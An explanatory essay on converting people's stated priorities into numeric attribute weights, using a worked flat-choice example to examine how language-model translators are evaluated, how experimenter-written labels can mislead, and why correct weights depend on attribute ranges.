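# Who decides the correct answer when stated values are turned into numeric weights

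## What it means to turn stated values into weights

People usually describe what they care about in words, but much of the software that ranks, plans or steers for them uses numbers. A person's *stated values* are what they say matters to them in a decision. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one feature of an option counts towards the option's total score. Decision analysts, who study how to choose among options that each have merits and drawbacks, have used interviews to work out people's weights for decades. Language models now produce weights from a sentence or two of text, and anyone who tests the models has to decide which weights are correct.

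### Three flats and one sentence

Someone looking for a flat says that a short commute matters more to them than rent. They have three flats to choose from.

| Flat | Rent per month | Commute | Rent plus 8 euros per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 euros | 50 minutes | 1,200 euros |
| B | 1,200 euros | 10 minutes | 1,280 euros |
| C | 950 euros | 30 minutes | 1,190 euros |

Suppose this person would pay 8 euros a month in extra rent for each minute off the commute, whether or not they could have told anyone so. The last column converts the minutes to euros at that rate. C is the best flat for them, 10 euros a month better than A and 90 better than B. Real evaluations have no such figure to look up, but assuming one here lets us see exactly where a method goes wrong.

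The standard way to express a trade-off like this in weights is the additive model:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option, and x₁, x₂ and so on are its levels on each *attribute*, a feature on which the options differ, such as rent. Each function vᵢ rates a level from 0 (the worst among the options) to 1 (the best). The weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1.

Flat A has the best rent and the worst commute, so it rates 1 for rent and 0 for commute, and B rates the reverse. C saves 250 of the 400 euros between the most expensive and the cheapest flat, which gives it 0.625 for rent, and its commute is halfway between the best and the worst, which gives it 0.5. Going from the worst commute to the best saves 40 minutes, worth 320 euros to this person at 8 euros a minute, and going from the worst rent to the best saves 400 euros. Dividing each amount by their total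 gives weights of 0.44 for commute and 0.56 for rent. The scores are 0.56 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.57 for C, which rank the flats in the same order as the comparison in euros.

The arithmetic behind those weights is correct, even though rent has the larger number and the person said the commute matters more. A weight in this model measures the value of moving from the worst level on the list to the best, so it changes when the list does. People who say that something "matters more" may not be referring to that move.

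The model also assumes a good deal about people. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used weights and 0-to-1 ratings to help the Ruhr University Bochum plan a carbon-free energy supply. They interviewed eleven stakeholders and scored 691 possible systems. Most of the interviewees cared more about an improvement where performance was poor than where it was already good, so their ratings followed curves rather than the straight lines used for the flats. The interviewees also largely rejected plain addition, which lets a good level on one attribute make up for a bad level on another at a constant rate. Bergup and colleagues therefore raised each rating to the power 0.2 before weighting and adding, then raised the sum to the power 5. Applied to the flats with the same weights, that formula gives C 0.57, A 0.05 and B 0.02, so a flat that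 is worst on any attribute scores close to zero. Addition is exactly right for the flat-hunter, who by stipulation trades minutes for euros at a constant rate, but someone has to check whether it is right for real people.

### What the translator receives and returns

The *speaker* is the person whose words are turned into weights, and the *translator* is the system that produces the weights. The translator receives the speaker's statement and a list of attributes, usually with definitions, and returns one number per attribute. A short program then multiplies, adds and sorts.

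*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents LISTEN, a system for choosing flights, headphones and exam timetables. In the version that uses weights, the prompt assigns the language model a role, defines the attributes, quotes the speaker's description of their priorities and specifies the output format. The model replies with weights. The program rescales every numerical attribute to run from 0 to 1, scores all the options and finds the winner. It then shows the model the winner, with its real price and other details, and asks for a critique and revised weights. In the example of the flats, a first guess of 0.7 for the commute would select B, and the model could then reconsider whether the speaker's sentence supports a rent of 1,200 euros. The speaker takes no part in these rounds, so the model learns only about the options.

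A translator can also state the trade-off itself and let a formula compute the weights. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model how many Swiss francs a given traveller would pay to save an hour, then converted the answer into the coefficients of a model that predicts choices. They did this because such coefficients have no natural units, so a language model has no basis for judging their size, but it can reason about francs per hour. The language model worked from a profile of the traveller (age band, income, purpose of the trip) rather than anything the traveller had said, but the same conversion would work for a statement. For the flat-hunter, the right answer would be 8 euros a minute.

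The uses vary in how much of this work a language model does. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned people's remarks about how a robot should move into four weights, for efficiency, speed, distance from obstacles and distance from people. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the weights for ranking feeds came from users' questionnaires or sliders, and a language model only scored the posts.

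Public planning has relied on interviews like the ones in Bochum, but language models have begun to supply the weights there too. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026), language-model agents simulate hospital stakeholders and produce the weights for scheduling decisions. Decisions based on the agents' average weights differed from those that allowed for uncertainty in the weights in ten of sixteen outpatient comparisons and five of six in the emergency department.

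### Understanding, recovery and decisions

An evaluation of a translator can test whether it interpreted the words correctly, whether it recovered what the speaker wants, or whether its weights lead to good decisions. Even with only three flats, a translator can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table below shows four possible replies to the flat-hunter's sentence. The last column gives the *decision loss*, which is how much worse the chosen flat is than the best one, by the speaker's own trade-off.

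| Weight on commute | Larger than the weight on rent? | Implied price of a minute | Flat chosen | Decision loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no | 4.29 euros | A | 10 euros |
| 0.44 | no | 8 euros | C | none |
| 0.52 | yes | 10.83 euros | C | none |
| 0.70 | yes | 23.33 euros | B | 90 euros |

Whether the translator understood the words is a question about language, so the natural judges are *readers*, meaning other people who know the language and can say what the sentence implies. A reader who takes "matters more" to mean "gets the larger weight" will accept 0.52 and 0.70 but reject 0.44, even though 0.44 is the speaker's true weight.

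The speaker is the natural judge of recovery, because the 8 euros is a fact about them that the sentence does not contain, and only 0.44 is right. Jovine and colleagues found the gap between the two judgements in their own data. They scored LISTEN against a ranking by the person who had written the description, and they also asked four other people to read the description and pick options. Many of these readers' top choices were not on the writer's ranked list. The rate means little, because there were only four readers and the lists held only 11 to 16 options out of as many as 4,938. Still, the readers had the writer's full instructions and could filter and sort the options as they liked.

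Without the speaker, one can still check whether a translator's answers agree with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked this in six language models, using flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most a described person would pay for an item and, separately, for the price change that would make two priced offers equally attractive. For the flat-hunter, B is worth 160 euros a month more than C before rent (20 minutes at 8 euros) and costs 250 more. The highest rent they would pay for B should therefore be 160 euros above the highest they would pay for C, and B's rent would have to fall by 90 euros to make the two equally attractive. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed persistently. If a person's preferences fit a single monetary scale, such disagreement means that at least some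 of the answers are wrong about them. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, as Ford and colleagues point out. A translator that valued every minute at 23 euros would give consistent answers but would wrongly choose flat B for this person.

Predicting what people choose is a better test, but a translator can score well on it by using what people in general want and nothing about the individual. Arcanjo and colleagues' method beat an uninformed baseline on all seven of their datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. On most of them, it did almost as well when the model had no information about the individual.

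If the aim is a good decision, the natural way to judge a weight is by the option it picks. Any commute weight between about 0.43 and 0.55 picks flat C, so a weight of 0.52 does no harm even though it is 0.08 too high. A weight of 0.42 is only 0.02 too low, but it changes the choice to flat A. That mistake costs only 10 euros a month. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this idea, with apartment choice among its tasks. The system should act if the same option is best under every preference compatible with what the person has said, and otherwise it should ask. Of the 321 mistakes recorded for GPT-6-Astra, 303 came on tasks where the model already had enough information to act.

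When success at a goal can be measured directly, the results show which weights work better, and nobody needs to know the correct ones. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, gave a language model the goal of driving laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. The model proposed weights for the rewards that train a racing agent, then revised them using statistics on the agent's driving. The agent completed 12% of its laps with the first weights and 80% after five revisions. When a human expert revised the weights from the same written summaries, the agent completed 94% of its laps after the fourth revision but 26% after the fifth.

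No single measure, like a lap time, shows which flat is best. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) uses a partial substitute in an audit of how language models recommend New York rentals. It counts a recommendation as a mistake, whatever the renter's priorities, if the same list held a flat that was cheaper, closer to work and no smaller. By that standard, 39% of the recommendations were mistakes, though the share ranged from 18% to 51% depending on how Lo put the lists together. The test cannot choose among A, B and C because none of them beats another on both rent and commute, so that choice depends entirely on how the speaker trades one off against the other.

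Lo's audit also has the clearest case of a model that interpreted a stated priority correctly but applied it badly. Changing one sentence about the renter's priority moved the median recommended rent by 646 dollars a month, in the right direction. Yet when the renter had said that rent mattered most, the recommendations were still about 606 dollars above the five cheapest suitable flats on the same list, and stating the priority as a strict rule made no material difference. The listings came mostly from the expensive end of the market, so these dollar amounts would not carry over to a typical renter. The recommendations got worse as the lists got longer. When every flat listed was suitable, the cheapest one appeared in 94% of answers for lists of ten and 54% for lists of eighty.

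These models picked flats directly, without using weights, and they seem to have had more trouble searching than understanding. That is a fair argument for using weights. Once the weights exist, a program can sort eighty flats as easily as ten, though the weights may still be wrong.

### Who could say which weights are right

An evaluation has to treat some weight, or set of weights, as the correct answer, or *label*, and someone needs the authority to set it. Two of the possible judges can do this without consulting the speaker. The experimenter who designs the test can set the label in advance, for instance by deciding that "matters more" means 0.7. Alternatively, a panel of readers can each say what weights the flat-hunter's sentence implies, and the evaluation can use their average or their range.

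The other candidates all need the speaker's input. The speaker can answer direct questions about weights or trade-offs, such as how much extra rent they would pay to save ten minutes. They can choose among real or hypothetical flats, and an analyst can work out which weights best explain the choices. Economists call a preference inferred from such choices a *revealed preference*. Or the speaker can look at the finished weights, or at the flat that scores highest under them, and say whether they accept the weights as their own.

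## Scoring against labels the experimenters wrote

The usual way to test a translator is to compare its weights with weights that the experimenters chose. They write or collect statements, decide which weights each statement should produce, run the translator, and average the distance between its weights and their own. For N statements and K attributes, the average is

error = (1 / NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ |ŵᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ|

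where ŵᵢⱼ is the translator's weight for attribute j in response to statement i, and wᵢⱼ is the label. An error of 0 means that every weight matches its label.

Suppose the experimenters decide that the flat-hunter's sentence means a weight of 0.7 on the commute. A translator that outputs the true weight, 0.44, gets an error of 0.26, while one that outputs 0.7 gets a perfect score, even though using that weight would lead this person to the worst of the three flats. The score is accurate only if 0.7 is correct, and nothing in the procedure checks whether it is.

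### A robot, 27 scenes and four weights

Sethuraman and colleagues published enough detail about a test of this kind for outsiders to check much of it. Their robot gets its weights in three steps. A vision model describes what the camera sees. A language model turns a person's remark into a written rule for similar scenes. Another language model call then turns the scene and the stored rules into four weights, for efficiency, speed, distance from obstacles and distance from people. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and they need not add up to 1.

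The researchers tested the system on 27 indoor scenes and wrote the correct weights for each by hand, using only 0 (minimal), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (maximal). The system worked from remarks by participants in a user study, but the researchers decided which numbers those remarks corresponded to.

The table below gives the errors of four language models when they could return any number from 0 to 1. The last two columns were recalculated from the four errors in each row.

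| Model | Efficiency | Obstacles | People | Speed | Printed mean | Plain average | Least possible vector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

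The printed means do not follow from the errors beside them. The paper's formula averages the size of the difference between predicted and correct weights over N items. If N counts scenes, the size is the square root of the sum of the four squared errors, and Mistral's mean should be at least about 0.23, but the printed value is 0.10. If N counts weights, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the formula is a plain average of the four errors. Rounding could just about explain why Mistral's average of 0.11 is printed as 0.10, but not why GPT-4o-mini's 0.24 is printed as 0.19. Both checks assume that the four errors are average absolute differences, which the paper does not state explicitly.

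The paper does not include the 27 sets of labels or the error for each scene, so readers cannot trace where the means came from. It also omits how often each label occurred, so the scores have no baseline. If 0, 0.5 and 1 were equally common, a translator that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.33, which is lower than Gemini's plain average. Still, the four models rank in the same order however the mean is calculated.

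The most informative number in the table is Gemini's error of 0.81 on the weight for distance from people. Answering 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.5, so Gemini must have put this weight nearer the wrong end of the scale in most scenes, unless it interpreted the ends of the scale differently from the researchers. GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem when the researchers restricted replies to tenths. Its error on the same weight rose from 0.15 to 0.61. Rounding to tenths moves a number by at most 0.05, so the format instruction had changed the model's answers beyond rounding them.

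The score covers all three steps, so a wrong weight is not necessarily a translation error. In a separate check on 70 images, the researchers' chosen vision model recognised 54% of the objects. If it misses a person, the weight for distance from people may be wrong even if the language model interprets the remark correctly.

The user study relied on participants' ratings instead. After one practice scene, twenty-four people described how they would want the robot to move in four scenes and compared the output of Mistral and GPT-4o side by side. On a seven-point scale, they gave Mistral's rules 6.35 and GPT-4o's 6.08, and the explanations of those rules 5.88 and 5.29. For the stage where the system produces weights, they rated whether the selected rules were relevant and the explanation clear, and the two models did not differ significantly. The participants never saw the robot act on the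 weights. Their ratings are good evidence that they recognised their wishes in the written rules, but someone can approve of the rule "keep well away from people" without having a view on whether 0.8 is the right weight for it.

In separate trials, the researchers ran the robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, five times per condition. When they told it to keep its distance from people, the average distance rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office, from 1.42 to 2.01 in the kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 in the supermarket. In the kitchen efficiency test, the robot's path became shorter, 2.96 metres instead of 3.26, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14. The researchers counted this as a success because they had defined efficiency as a short path, but a person who asks a robot to be efficient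 may well mean that it should take less time.

### How much error the labels add

Labels that allow only three values introduce rounding error. Suppose the true weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the experimenters round each one to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1. A true weight of 0.6 gets the label 0.5, and 0.8 gets the label 1. The rounding error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.25, so it averages 0.125. A translator that returned the true weight every time would therefore score an average error of 0.125 per weight.

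This is an original calculation, not a figure from Sethuraman and colleagues. It assumes that the true weights are evenly spread, but nobody knows how they were spread in the 27 scenes. The error shrinks towards zero if they cluster near 0, 0.5 and 1, and grows towards 0.25 if they cluster around 0.25 and 0.75.

Mistral's error, whether 0.10 or 0.11, is lower than a perfect translator's would be under the even spread. This is possible because the scoring rewards round numbers. A translator that always rounded the true weight to the nearest of 0, 0.5 or 1 would match every label and score an error of 0, beating the perfect translator even though its weights would be off by 0.125 on average.

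Under the same assumptions, a translator's average error against the labels can differ from its average error against the true weights by up to 0.125 in either direction. This can lower one translator's measured error while raising another's, so in the worst case it can reverse any gap smaller than 0.25. Mistral's lead over Gemini is too large to be reversed this way, at 0.34 in the printed means and 0.29 between their plain averages. Mistral's lead of 0.04 over GPT-4o could be reversed, so it is weak evidence of which of the two came closer to what the speakers wanted.

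Sethuraman and colleagues found that Mistral was significantly better than the other models, so its lead is unlikely to come from a few lucky scenes. But a significance test does not rule out bias in the labels. The researchers scored all the models against the same labels, and a rounding habit that favours one model will favour it across many scenes.

Finer labels would reduce the rounding error. With labels in tenths, a perfect translator would have an average error of 0.025 by the same calculation. But the experimenters would then have to know whether a remark means 0.6 or 0.7, which they can rarely tell from the remark alone.

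### Weights drawn first and worded afterwards

Some experimenters draw weights at random, have a language model put them into words, and test whether the translator can recover the weights from those words. The original weights serve as the correct answer, so nobody has to judge what a sentence means.

*LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested a route planner in this way. The planner fits errands into a trip from an airport to a university and needs one weight for the quality of the places visited and one for the distance travelled. The researchers generated 1,000 requests, each with a pair of weights that were multiples of 0.1 and added up to 1. GPT-4o turned each pair, together with the errands and any deadline, into an instruction that did not contain the weights. Twelve language models then estimated the weights from the instructions, with and without a prompt to reason step by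 step.

OpenAI's o1 with step-by-step reasoning had the highest similarity, 90.76%, which means its weights were off by about 0.09 on average. It also identified every errand correctly. For weights drawn evenly from 0 to 1 in tenths, a translator that always replied 0.5 would score 72.7%. One that sorted each instruction correctly into low (0 to 0.3), middle (0.4 to 0.6) or high (0.7 to 1), and then gave the best single number for that group, would score 90.9%, about the same as o1.

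Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern in the replies. The models' estimates hardly changed as the true weight rose from 0 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 1, and estimates for weights in between clustered around 0.5. They took this to mean that the models can classify a preference roughly but have difficulty with small numerical differences.

Scoring against these labels may be unfair to the models. In one example from the dataset, the weight for quality was 0.9, and GPT-4o's instruction asked for places with high ratings because these were "more important today". Of the 24 estimates, 16 were 0.7 and none was 0.9. Nothing in that wording distinguishes 0.9 from 0.7, and a careful human reader might well have picked 0.7 too. If GPT-4o used much the same words for both weights, no translator could have recovered the difference from the instruction. The score doesn't show whether GPT-4o left the information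 out or the translator missed it. Yuan and colleagues remark that being in a hurry could mean anything from 0.7 to 0.9 for distance.

A high score on such a test shows that the translator can recover the weights the writer was given. We can conclude that it would also recover people's weights from their words only if we assume that people with those weights would use the same words as the writer, and the flat-hunter would not. If experimenters drew the flat-hunter's true weights, 0.44 for the commute and 0.56 for rent, a language model would probably write that rent matters slightly more, and a good translator would return something close to 0.44 for the commute. But the real flat-hunter, with these weights, said that the commute matters more, so the same translator would probably give the commute a weight above 0.5.

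There are two general reasons to doubt the assumption. First, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) recounts decades of research showing that people attach widely varying numbers even to common words for probability. Words for importance may be no more precise. Second, *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) objects that randomly generated preferences may be unrealistic and may have no meaningful description in words, so its simulation of auction bidders starts with a written description of each person. The realism then depends on how well a language model imitates people when it answers from that description.

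Language models have imitated people poorly in at least one related setting. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models as stand-ins for survey respondents. The models predicted individuals' answers no better than simple predictors that used no language model, and their answers tied attitudes to demographic identity much more strongly than real people's do. More capable models had the same faults. Experimenters should therefore compare simulated speakers with real ones before relying on them, although the result does not show that simulated speakers use the wrong words, since answering a survey is different from putting one's priorities into words.

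Newer tests often hide a preference in a simulated speaker and let the translator find it through conversation. In the *ParetoChat* experiments (Ceyhan, 2026), a language model plays a decision maker who does not know their own preferences at first. A hidden formula assigns a value to each solution the decision maker sees. They learn from these values what they like and ask for changes in ordinary language, and the translator turns each request into weights, targets or limits for an optimiser. Ceyhan uses the hidden formula to score the solutions, not the weights. The experiments do not show whether people would phrase their requests as the language model does.

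*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) deliberately varies the phrasing by having simulated parents and principals express preferences either vaguely or precisely. The 109 constructed preferences concern the scheduling of school start times in San Francisco. Testing them with two kinds of feedback and eight versions of the system produced 3,488 conversations. Comparing the vague speakers with the precise ones can show how much a system depends on clear wording, though a language model still writes the vague statements.

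### What experimenters' labels can support

Experimenters still have good reasons to write their own labels. The most obvious is that collecting labels from people takes time. *PowerLens* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a phone's settings to save power, and its test needed preferred values for 18 settings in each of 720 situations. At 15 minutes per situation, people would have needed 180 hours, or 36 hours for each of the five user profiles. (The paper gives 180 hours per profile, which doesn't match its own figures.) The researchers instead had GPT-5.4 generate the values from descriptions of the profiles. A small test can use real speakers, as Jovine and colleagues did.

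Written labels also make a test repeatable. Experimenters can score later models against the same answers, whereas participants on a panel may have left or changed their minds. If experimenters fix the labels before they see any output, they also can't accept a reply just because it seems plausible, which is a risk when people judge weights the model has already produced.

Constructed labels are especially useful for isolating a fault. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a profile of a user's values and preferred style, along with two replies to a question, and asked which reply the user would prefer. The best models were right more than 99% of the time when they saw only the relevant part of the profile, but less than 75% of the time when they saw all of it, including some 200 statements about values. The researchers had built the profiles and the replies,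 so they could change only how much of the profile a model saw and attribute the drop to the extra material. The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because they had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 already picked the intended reply from the relevant part alone.

Every correct answer in that test is a direction, stating which of two replies suits the user better. Experimenters can usually get directions right without asking anybody. If the flat-hunter's sentence changes from "the commute matters more than rent" to "rent matters more than the commute", the weight on the commute should fall, and experimenters can tell that a rise is wrong without knowing the true weight. A weight that stays the same suggests that the translator has ignored what the person said about that attribute. A test made of such pairs would catch an error like Gemini's with distance from people, and three-point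 labels are good enough for it.

Even a test of direction can mislead if the prompt contains the answers. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, used no labels for the weights and checked in a simulator whether the car's driving changed as a passenger had asked. Their prompt, however, specified which weights the language model should raise or lower in several situations. For strong acceleration, for example, the model was to raise the weight on keeping to the target speed and lower the penalty on accelerating and braking. This is a sensible way to build a reliable product, but it makes a correct change weaker evidence that the model can work out the direction from a passenger's words.

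Experimenters can also label order, which is a little riskier. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, ranked ten words of degree from "slightly" to "drastically" and had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide how much of a team's time should go to innovation when asked to increase it by each degree. Stronger words generally led to larger shares (rank correlation 0.85), but the ten words produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50%. When the request included the current share of 75%, all ten words led to 80%. Tabach did not have to decide how many percentage points "somewhat" is worth to get these results.

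Tabach's ranking of the ten words by strength may be wrong. It is based partly on a standard grammar of English, which lists only three of the words, and Tabach had not yet checked it with people. The model gave "moderately" a share of 45%, less than it gave "slightly". That counts as a mistake under the ranking, but Tabach suggests that the model may have treated the word as a request for restraint. Few people would dispute that "drastically" is stronger than "slightly", so an experimenter can safely label that pair. For words next to each other in the ranking, several readers should confirm the order first, and they may not agree.

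Experimenters cannot settle the exact sizes of the weights alone, even if they are experts. In the racing game of Afonso and colleagues, the specialist who competed with a language model started with weights under which the car did not complete a single lap, and needed several revisions to find good ones. If the experimenters had used the specialist's first attempt as the label, a translator would have earned a perfect score by reproducing weights that do not work. That failure was obvious within one round of training, but an experimenter who writes 0.7 for the flat-hunter's commute gets no comparable feedback.

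A model's predictions can be tested against the choices people make, a check that is missing when the model is scored only against numbers the experimenters wrote. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes experiments in which people could edit a written description of what a model had inferred about their preferences. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the edits made the model better at predicting choices it had not seen.

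Most of the models in the robot and route-planning tests are two years old or more, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The weaknesses in the test design would affect newer models too. A better model would still lose points for returning 0.6 where the label is 0.5, and it could not recover a difference between 0.7 and 0.9 that the writer never put into words.

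## Fixing what the numbers refer to

The correct weight for the commute depends on which flats are on the list, so even experimenters who knew the flat-hunter perfectly could not write down one correct number. Rents on the original list run from 800 to 1,200 euros and commutes from 10 to 50 minutes, which makes the correct weight 0.44. Suppose a letting agent adds flat D, at 820 euros a month and 90 minutes from work. The flat-hunter would never choose D, because flat A is both cheaper and closer. They would still pay 8 euros to save a minute, but the *range* of commutes, the difference between the longest and the shortest on the list, has grown from 40 minutes to 80. At 8 euros a minute, that range is now worth 640 euros, against 400 for the range of rents, so the correct weight rises to 640/1,040, or 0.62.

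The larger weight belongs to the attribute the speaker said matters more if D is on the list, and to the other attribute if D is not. So experimenters cannot say which of two attributes should get the larger weight until they know the ranges.

The table below shows what three commute weights imply if nobody adjusts them when D arrives.

| Weight on commute | Price of a minute, flats A to C | Flat chosen | Price of a minute, flats A to D | Flat chosen |
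|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 8 euros | C | 4 euros | A |
| 0.62 | 16 euros | B | 8 euros | C |
| 0.70 | 23.33 euros | B | 11.67 euros | C |

A fixed label of 0.7 selects B, the worst of the three flats for this person. Adding a flat that nobody wants changes the selection to C, the best, but only by luck, because the label then implies that a minute is worth 11.67 euros, still nearly 50% more than the person would pay. The weight of 0.44, which was exactly right for three flats, now gives A.

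### The range rule

Let kᵢ be what one unit of attribute i is worth to the speaker, in any common currency, and let Rᵢ be the range of that attribute on the list. If every unit is worth the same, the whole range is worth kᵢRᵢ, and the weight is that amount as a share of the total:

wᵢ = kᵢRᵢ / (k₁R₁ + k₂R₂ + … + kₙRₙ)

Dividing one weight by another cancels the total:

wᵢ / wⱼ = (kᵢ / kⱼ) × (Rᵢ / Rⱼ)

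The first factor is the speaker's trade-off, which is 8 euros a minute for the flat-hunter. The second factor depends only on the list. When the range of commutes doubles, the ratio of the two weights doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. The commute weight less than doubles because the weights have to add up to 1.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derived a version that also works when some units are worth more than others. Let T be the value of the new range divided by the value of the old one, as the speaker sees it. An attribute that had the weight w should then get

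w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

For the flat-hunter, T is 2, and the formula raises the weight from 0.44 to 0.62. Someone who minded each minute beyond the fiftieth only half as much would value the wider range at 480 euros instead of 640, so T would be 1.5 and the new weight 0.55. The evaluator therefore needs to know both how long the added stretch is and how the speaker values it.

### Two ways to ask about a stated range

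People seldom mention ranges when they talk about what matters. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes a job-seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who would not take an otherwise worse job for another 10 Finnish marks. Decision analysts have two standard procedures that include the range in the question.

*Swing weighting* asks people to compare improvements. With flats A, B and C it goes like this:

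1. The analyst describes an imaginary flat with the worst level of everything on the list, so 1,200 euros and 50 minutes.
2. The speaker chooses which single attribute they would move to its best level. Cutting the rent to 800 euros saves this person 400 euros, while cutting the commute to 10 minutes is worth 320, so they choose rent. The analyst gives that swing 100 points.
3. The speaker compares the other swing with the first. It is worth 80% as much to them, so it gets 80 points.
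4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 180, which gives 0.56 for rent and 0.44 for the commute.

If D is on the list, the imaginary flat is 90 minutes away. The speaker then chooses the commute first and gives the rent swing 62.5 points, and the weights come out at 0.62 and 0.38. (Real people would probably say 60 or 65.)

The UK government recommends this procedure to its analysts in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) and tells them not to derive weights from importance alone. It gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to the family, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to distinguish them.

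The *trade-off method* replaces points with a search for two equally good options:

1. The analyst describes one flat with the worst rent and the best commute (1,200 euros, 10 minutes) and another with the best rent and the worst commute (800 euros, 50 minutes). The flat-hunter prefers the second, so the range of rents counts for more.
2. The analyst raises the rent of the preferred flat until the speaker likes both flats equally. For this person that happens at 880 euros.
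3. Equally good flats must have equal scores. A rent of 880 euros rates 0.8 on the scale from 1,200 to 800, so the commute weight is 0.8 times the rent weight. Since the two add up to 1, they are 0.44 and 0.56.

The last step needs a rating for 880 euros, and the straight line used to get it is an assumption. If the flat-hunter cared more about avoiding the highest rents, so that 880 euros rated 0.9, the same answer would give a commute weight of 0.47. But the answer has the advantage of not depending on a scale. After D appeared, the flat-hunter would still find 880 euros with a 50-minute commute as good as 1,200 euros with a 10-minute one, and the analyst could use that to work out new weights.

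### How far people adjust

People do badly when asked to revise their weights after a range changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 24 psychology students weight six attributes of flats and six attributes of sites for a gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for new weights. The students had instructions to take ranges into account. Twenty managed to follow the method, which gave 40 new weights. Only one of these was correct, though 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five stayed the same.

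The required changes may have been too small to notice, so the researchers gave 69 other students a much simpler problem about three cars that differed only in fuel economy and heaviness. The experimenter counted fuel economy twice as much as heaviness, then supposed that every car's miles per gallon had doubled. The ratio of the weights should then go from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave exactly the right answer. The other 35 received instructions that presupposed a change, and 14 moved the weight the wrong way while seven moved it the right way.

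Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people think of an attribute's importance as fairly stable from one situation to the next. If so, many of the 24 were answering a different question from the one the experimenters had in mind. The same could be true of the flat-hunter. Someone who says the commute matters more may well be thinking of a range of commutes, but not necessarily the range on the list.

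The weights people give depend heavily on how they are asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments comparing direct ratings of importance with swing weights and the trade-off method. In one task, described in *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000), people weighed a job's starting salary, from 25,000 to 35,000 dollars, against its vacation days, which ran either from 10 to 20 or from 5 to 25. Because the second range of days is twice as wide, vacation should have had twice as much weight relative to salary. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range, while the weights from the other two methods did, though by less than they should have. The trade-off method also gave the most important attribute more weight than either of the other methods did.

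Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, likewise found too little adjustment with both methods they tested. People adjusted less when they stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression. To measure adjustment, they created an index that divides the actual change in the ratio w/(1 − w) after the range changes by the required change, so 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected results from several studies. Von Nitzsch and Weber's values averaged 0.34 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. Fischer's were 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for the trade-off method.

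If the flat-hunter's index were 0.34, the commute weight would rise from 0.44 to only 0.52 when D arrives. That implies 5.36 euros a minute, so the flat-hunter would choose flat A. Even with an index of 0.78, the best figure for the trade-off method, the weight would be 0.59 and the choice would still be A. Choosing A by mistake costs 10 euros a month, so adjusting weights poorly doesn't always lead to a poor decision. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt came to much the same conclusion about their first experiment, where the students' new weights led to a different choice from the correct weights in only three of 40 cases.

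The damage is greater when an important attribute hardly varies. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching those prices over the whole scale gives the cheapest car the highest possible score for price and the most expensive car the lowest. The cheapest car wins by a wide margin, although it has the worst fuel economy and style and performs no better than the $16,000 car. Monat calculates that it would still win if the buyer adjusted the weights with an index of 0.62.

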